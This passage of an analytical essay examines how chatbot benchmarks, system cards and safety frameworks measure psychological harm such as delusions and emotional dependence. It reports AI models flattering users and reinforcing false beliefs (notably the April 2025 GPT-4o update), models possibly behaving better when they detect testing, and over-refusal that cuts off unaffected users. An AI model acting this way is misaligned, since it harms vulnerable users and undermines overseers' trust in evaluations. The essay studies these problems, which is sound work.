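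*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for emotional attachment and dependence, describes the same process, in which a user expresses a little attachment, the chatbot accepts it, and the user then expresses slightly more.

How much of the conversation the judge sees also matters. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which adapts the psychosis-bench rubric, the judge receives the three previous turns and rates only the latest exchange. By the time it reached the letter, it would no longer see the bus driver's original question, which shows that he once had doubts. In psychosis-bench, the judge sees the whole conversation but still rates one reply at a time.

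Asking at the end whether the user has become more convinced works for real transcripts but not for simulated ones. The scripted user in psychosis-bench becomes certain in the third phase whatever the model replies, and Kimi-K2 may escalate because it is instructed to play a suggestible character. It would be better to record how long a model goes without challenging a belief, which in this example is the entire conversation. The turn-by-turn grades of Kirgis and colleagues make this possible. They found that conversations with almost the same total for a behaviour could develop very differently.

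### What the companies publish

AI companies report many of their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* describes test sets for emotional reliance and mental health that the company created in October 2025. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI added both to its standard checks before release. The mental health set covers signs of isolated delusions, psychosis and mania, which OpenAI's existing self-harm tests did not address.

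OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, gives results for long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 |

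These scores would be lower if OpenAI counted conversations instead of replies. If failures were independent and each conversation had 20 replies, a score of 0.981 would mean at least one failure in about a third of conversations. OpenAI stresses that the cases are deliberately difficult and that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

The new model scored lower on all three tests, but OpenAI reports that only the drop on self-harm was statistically significant. Failures on emotional reliance more than tripled, from 1.1% to 3.9%. If messages were independent, about 240 per model would have been enough for that increase to be significant. So either the test was small or the failures were concentrated in a few conversations, and either way the test could miss a real deterioration.

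OpenAI did not see more undesirable replies when it tried the model on live users, and it said it would investigate the discrepancy. Real users may be easier to handle than the simulated ones, or the live measurements may miss some bad replies.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) comes closer to the bus driver's problem. It includes conversations that reveal an intention to self-harm only when read as a whole. OpenAI reports significant gains on these and better results on emotional reliance among teenagers.

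Anthropic's published tests have focused more on suicide and self-harm. In December 2025 it described tests with single messages, sorted into clear risk, harmless requests and ambiguous cases such as fiction. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. It dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in Anthropic's own app. Other companies building products on these models would have to write their own.

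The mental health section of Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one part on suicide and self-harm and another on disordered eating. Delusions and emotional dependence have no heading of their own, although the card's broader audit of the model's behaviour may partly cover them.

External tests allow some comparison with Google. In Transluce's test, Gemini 2.5 was among the models that most often reinforced delusions or mania. In DelusionEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusional behaviours in 64.1% of replies, more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (56.0%).

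### Whether better scores mean less harm

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. These benchmarks measure a model's conduct. They can't measure distress, because a simulated user has none, and in a replayed transcript the real user never reads the new reply. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a benchmark in which experts check the scenarios, the simulated conversations and the judge's verdicts. These checks can reveal an unrealistic simulated user or an unreliable judge, but they can't show whether the conduct in the rubric is the conduct that harms people.

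Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that, in experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. This supports penalising flattery, though stubbornness after one conversation is very different from a delusion. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives less support for inferring harm from a chatbot's conduct, because warmer chatbots increased attachment without a discernible effect on average wellbeing. Neither study tested whether a model with a better benchmark score harms fewer people.

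Car makers face a similar problem, since a crash-test dummy can't be injured. In 2002 the Swedish researchers Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared crash-test ratings with injuries in real collisions. They found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. When chatbot companies try new models on live users, they could do something similar by assigning the models at random and sending everyone a short questionnaire a month later.

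Developers can fairly reply that they can change a model's conduct before release. A trial large enough to detect rare harm could take longer than the time between two model releases, even where it would be ethical. Engineers can also use a rubric to see which replies to fix. Some conduct, such as encouraging suicide, is unacceptable whatever a trial might find.

This reply is weaker when a behaviour's effects are uncertain. Transluce describes half of its 14 behaviours, including helping with fiction about suicide, as exploratory and less clear-cut. Refusing to help with such fiction might protect a user who is writing about their own plans, but it might also take away a harmless way of coping. A developer can reduce the score for such behaviour without knowing whether doing so helps anyone.

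A model may also behave better in a test than in use if it detects that it is being tested. In DelusionEval, the software that removed personal details replaced names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, which look out of place in a casual chat. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested limits what its alignment evaluations of GPT-6 Astra can show. Those evaluations mostly concern other behaviour, but the same problem could make mental health scores too favourable. However, GPT-5.6 did worse in the test than in live use, so test awareness can't explain that discrepancy.

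None of these benchmarks scores the humiliation of someone outside the conversation. This may not matter much for images like those in Louisiana, because a tester can check whether the model refuses to make a fake nude image of a real person. OpenAI already tests whether its models produce forbidden sexual content, including content involving minors. Such tests don't help when an app's maker wants it to produce such images. They also can't detect a general loss of trust in recordings, since a video generator could make many individually harmless clips that break no rules but leave viewers less willing to believe real footage.

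## How the gaps affect safety priorities

Poor measurement distorts priorities if a company or government would have decided differently with better information about psychological harm. Direct evidence of this is rare because it requires an inside account of a decision and the information behind it. OpenAI has published one such account. Severity thresholds and expert rankings can show that psychological harm gets little weight, but readers have to infer why.

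### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in the last stage of training, the model learns to write replies that score highly on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

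The company had four kinds of check before release:

- Automated tests of personality and of skills such as maths and coding generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. They also covered questions about suicide and health.
- A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, and seemed to like it.
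- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said that it felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery.

None of the release tests measured flattery, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The update's metrics were good but a few testers were uneasy, and the company released it because the users who tried it had responded well. On 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update completely, and it later described the release as "the wrong call".

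Willison (2025), a software developer, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the testers' judgment. That is right in hindsight, but if a company held back every model that seemed slightly off to someone, it would release very few. The more specific error was treating approval as a sign of quality when flattery raises approval. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Sharma and colleagues later found a similar problem with Claude, whose users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs.

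The episode is weaker evidence about distress, because nobody measured whether the update harmed anyone in the few days it was live. User feedback and monitoring also led OpenAI to correct the mistake quickly, but only in its most obvious form. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT his question about pi on 6 May, about a week after OpenAI had restored the earlier model.

A test for flattery also might not have stopped the release. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches on the basis of proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. In August 2026 it faced a similar choice with GPT-5.6, which did significantly worse than its predecessor on a self-harm test but no worse with live users, and OpenAI released it. It may have had good reasons, since the test consisted of deliberately difficult cases, but a bad score evidently doesn't always stop a release.

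### What companies count as severe

Nine days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs its most serious safety decisions. The framework counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tests new models for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI won't release it without adequate safeguards.

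An area gets this treatment only if its risk meets five criteria. The last two columns of the table apply these criteria to diffuse harm, which OpenAI's document does not do.

| Criterion | What it requires | Delusions among chatbot users | Loss of trust in recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path to severe harm | Yes for individuals, unclear for thousands | Unclear |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Partly, with simulated users | No accepted test |
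| Severe | Harm above the threshold | Only if many cases count together | Only through indirect effects |
| Net new | An outcome that the tools of 2021 could not produce | Arguable | Arguable, since faked images are old |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can remedy | Usually neither | Gradual, but perhaps hard to reverse |

The second criterion can keep a risk off the list solely because no good test for it exists. Dropping that criterion would not put delusions on the list, because they would still have trouble meeting the criteria for severity and timing. OpenAI deliberately made the criteria strict so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work covers lesser harms.

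Poor measurement matters more for the severity threshold, which doesn't require all the injuries to come from one event. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If ChatGPT gravely injured one in 100,000 of them, those 9,000 injuries would cross the threshold, provided that "grave injury" includes mental illness. No trial so far could detect a rate that low. Psychological harm could therefore be severe by OpenAI's definition without anyone being able to show it.

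The same revision removed persuasion, the area closest to loss of trust. OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria and that many of its risks need solutions from society as a whole. It pointed instead to its ban on political manipulation, its investigations of influence operations and its support for standards that record where content came from. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue rather than a core risk.

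The EU Code of Practice is formally broader. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the kinds of systemic risk that companies that sign it must look for, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and societal well-being. Widespread delusions could be a risk to public health, and a loss of trust could be a risk to societal well-being. But CSET explains that companies must assess only four specified risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They have to identify any other risks themselves, which is harder when there is little data.

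OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Code and with California's law, covers only these four risks. It defines three capability tiers for each risk except harmful manipulation, which has none. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor use after release. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations and election interference, so a chatbot that simply agrees with a lonely user would not clearly count. The document also mentions a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but the harm must come from a single incident, as in California's law. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

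A company can include manipulation in its safety framework even though it is hard to measure. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for it five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, although this threshold too concerns misuse on a severe scale. Executives also think about risks their frameworks leave out. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’* (2025) reports that Sam Altman mentioned models' effect on mental health, alongside computer security, when he advertised the job.

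### How 272 experts ranked the risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own. For risks in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels that the MIT AI Incident Tracker also uses. Everyone also chose the three risks that concerned them most.

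"Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on AI, is the risk closest to Brooks's case. It ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have come to mind easily, or that experts cared about something the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

The scale could well explain part of this, since none of its ten types of harm is psychological. One expert justified a rating for overreliance with the example of lawyers who had used invented material in court, which "could easily cost $10k for a single case". That amount is the scale's threshold between negligible and minor financial loss. The scale has no comparable figure for a person who becomes dependent on a chatbot. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have concentrated on harms that are easy to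 quantify.

Humiliating sexual images fall under the risk category "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". One expert rated this category by the cost of financial scams, which the expert put at over $20 billion a year. So an expert could give it a high rating without considering what happened to the girl in Louisiana.

Other results count against the simple claim that poorly measured risks get low priority. "Loss of consensus reality", the decline of a shared sense of what is true, is as diffuse as any harm, yet it ranked in the top five, with 21.6% of experts choosing it as a top concern. False information came fifth by severity. The scale mentions trust, though only at the catastrophic level. Misuse of dangerous AI capabilities also ranked near the top, although no catastrophe has occurred from which to calculate a rate. Experts evidently worry about some risks without good data, so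 a missing category on the scale may matter more than missing data.

Even this is an inference, because only the 111 experts who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity, while all 272 could choose it as a top concern. The two rankings therefore partly reflect the views of different people. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. The average severity of the top five risks ranges only from 3.44 to 3.49. A direct test would be to give half the experts the same scale with an added column for psychological harm and see whether overreliance ranked higher in their ratings.

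### Which incidents get a response

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined what happened after 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Editors had tagged 163 reports, on 48 incidents, as responses from the system's developer or deployer. Only five were unprompted official statements from the organisation. The others included companies' replies to journalists and reactions from victims and lawmakers.

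Incidents were more likely to have a tagged response when neither the developer nor the deployer was known. A single organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents with both parties unknown made up 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with a response. Most of these anonymous cases involved deepfakes, and Richards and colleagues think other people acted because there was no one to hold responsible.

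Their main example is a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nude images of female pupils circulated in 2023. As in Louisiana, adults had trouble finding the images, and the police recovered none. But parents organised meetings, and a 14-year-old who said she was one of more than 30 victims founded a charity and campaigned in Washington. New Jersey committed to drafting new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill.

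Humiliation can therefore influence policy without financial loss, injury or a surviving image, but only if victims are willing to speak in public, and most are not. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, nearly a third of adult victims of image-based abuse had told nobody.

Companies also seem to respond more fully to harmed organisations than to harmed individual users. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages. When another of its products harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened an investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it rests on very few cases. They recorded which groups an incident harmed but not whether the harm was psychological. Adding that label and comparing incidents with similar press coverage would show whether companies respond less often to distress than to injuries or lost money.

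### What changed after lawsuits over deaths

In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI. A year later, after more lawsuits and questions from regulators, the company announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. The rule followed publicity about deaths, but it covers every minor, including those who were only becoming withdrawn or dependent. It doesn't protect adults, and it takes the chatbots away from teenagers who benefited from them.

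OpenAI's changes went further in addressing harms other than suicide. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. It introduced parental controls the following month and later announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. In October 2025, it said ChatGPT would address less visible harm by suggesting breaks in long sessions, supporting users' relationships with other people and avoiding affirming unfounded beliefs. It introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health the same month.

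OpenAI published scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5 on difficult conversations. They show the share of replies that met its standards.

| Topic | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| Other mental health problems | 27% | 92% |

The August version did best on suicide, the only one of the three areas that OpenAI had long included in its baseline tests. Within about two months, the scores on the other two had caught up. This fits the idea that companies fix what they measure, but the three sets of conversations may not have been equally hard. OpenAI also wrote the standards and trained the October model to meet them. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with the October model giving 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o.

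It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed. In May, before the Raines sued, OpenAI had promised to add tests for flattery, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. The publicity may have sped up work that would have happened anyway. The new tests concern people who talk to ChatGPT, so they don't address humiliation by someone else or a general loss of trust in recordings.

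### Whether catastrophic risks deserve priority anyway

Better measurement of distress might not change safety priorities if catastrophes do far more expected harm (probability multiplied by size). If a catastrophe killed a million people who each had 40 years left to live, they would lose 40 million years of life in total. At a probability of 1% over five years, the expected loss is 400,000 years. Mild anxiety has a disability weight of 0.030, so AI would have to keep about 2.7 million additional people mildly anxious for all five years to do as much harm. That is about 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users, an effect too small for existing trials to rule out.

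The comparison depends on the probability of catastrophe. Experts in the Delphi study put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, which would raise the number of anxious people needed to match the expected harm to about 57 million. This overstates the expected deaths, because the experts' definition also included purely financial catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records. Forecasting tournaments that used stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Even a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, or 3.2 million years of life lost. The argument for giving catastrophic risks most of the attention therefore holds even when the probabilities are quite uncertain.

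Priorities also depend on how much harm an extra hour or dollar would prevent. The Delphi study did not ask which risks are easiest to reduce, so it does not show that distress should get almost no time or money. Testing a chatbot for flattery before release is cheap and takes little away from work on biological weapons. To decide how to divide a budget, a company would need to know how many people chatbots make ill who would otherwise have stayed well, how long they stay ill, and how much further spending would reduce each risk. Nobody has published these figures for psychological harm.

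### Whether a few deaths get too much attention

The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them would have discussed their plans with it, and their families might find the transcripts. Published cases therefore can't show that chatbots increase the number of suicides. Coverage of these cases may have influenced the experts in the Delphi study, whose first round began within weeks of the Raines' lawsuit.

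However, the same figures show how much harm could go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, about 800 more people would die each year, far more than the press has reported. Hardly anyone would notice this increase, or a 1% decrease. Total harm can also rise with use even as the average reply improves, as Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025.

A randomised comparison of two versions of a chatbot could in principle settle the question, but not quickly. Even if OpenAI split all its users into two equal groups and learned of every death, it would need nearly four years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference in deaths. Researchers would have to study more common outcomes, such as hospital treatment for self-harm. They could also compare the chat logs of people who died with those of similar users who did not, to see whether harmful replies were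 more frequent before a death. If they were not, this would support the view that the coverage has exaggerated the danger.

### Vague claims and refused help

If regulators and courts gave more weight to reported distress, people would have more reason to report it, including some who mainly wanted compensation. Clinicians reading a chatbot's reply disagree about a quarter of the time on whether it is desirable, and judging a stranger's suffering from a short complaint must be harder. Many weak claims could also make officials sceptical of serious ones.

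This objection can be tested. Clinicians could interview a random sample of people who had reported distress, read their conversations and record how many accounts the evidence supported. Repeating this after reporting became easier would show whether the quality of reports had fallen. If it had not, vague claims would still need checking, but their vagueness would not justify ignoring them.

The danger that chatbots will refuse people who need help is more serious. At the 99.5% specificity used in earlier examples, a chatbot that ended every conversation flagged by a classifier would cut off nearly four unaffected users for every affected one. The affected users might also lose something valuable. The Danish psychiatric notes describe 32 patients whose chatbot use might have helped them and 38 whose use might have harmed them.

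Chatbots can respond to distress without refusing to talk. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. In the recommended reply, the chatbot says plainly that this is impossible, acknowledges the fear, suggests a calming exercise and encourages the user to contact a friend, a doctor or a crisis line. In another example, a user says they prefer talking to AI to talking to people. The chatbot replies that it is there to add to the good things people offer, not to replace them. A lonely person could find that sensible or could take it as a rejection, and a score for the reply doesn't distinguish between these reactions.

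A trial could randomly assign consenting users to a stricter or a more permissive version of a chatbot, then ask them a month later how they felt and whether they had found help elsewhere. The researchers would have to keep in touch with people who stopped using the chatbot. If distressed users left because the stricter version turned them away, they would no longer appear in the company's logs, and that version could seem to have reduced distress even if it hadn't.
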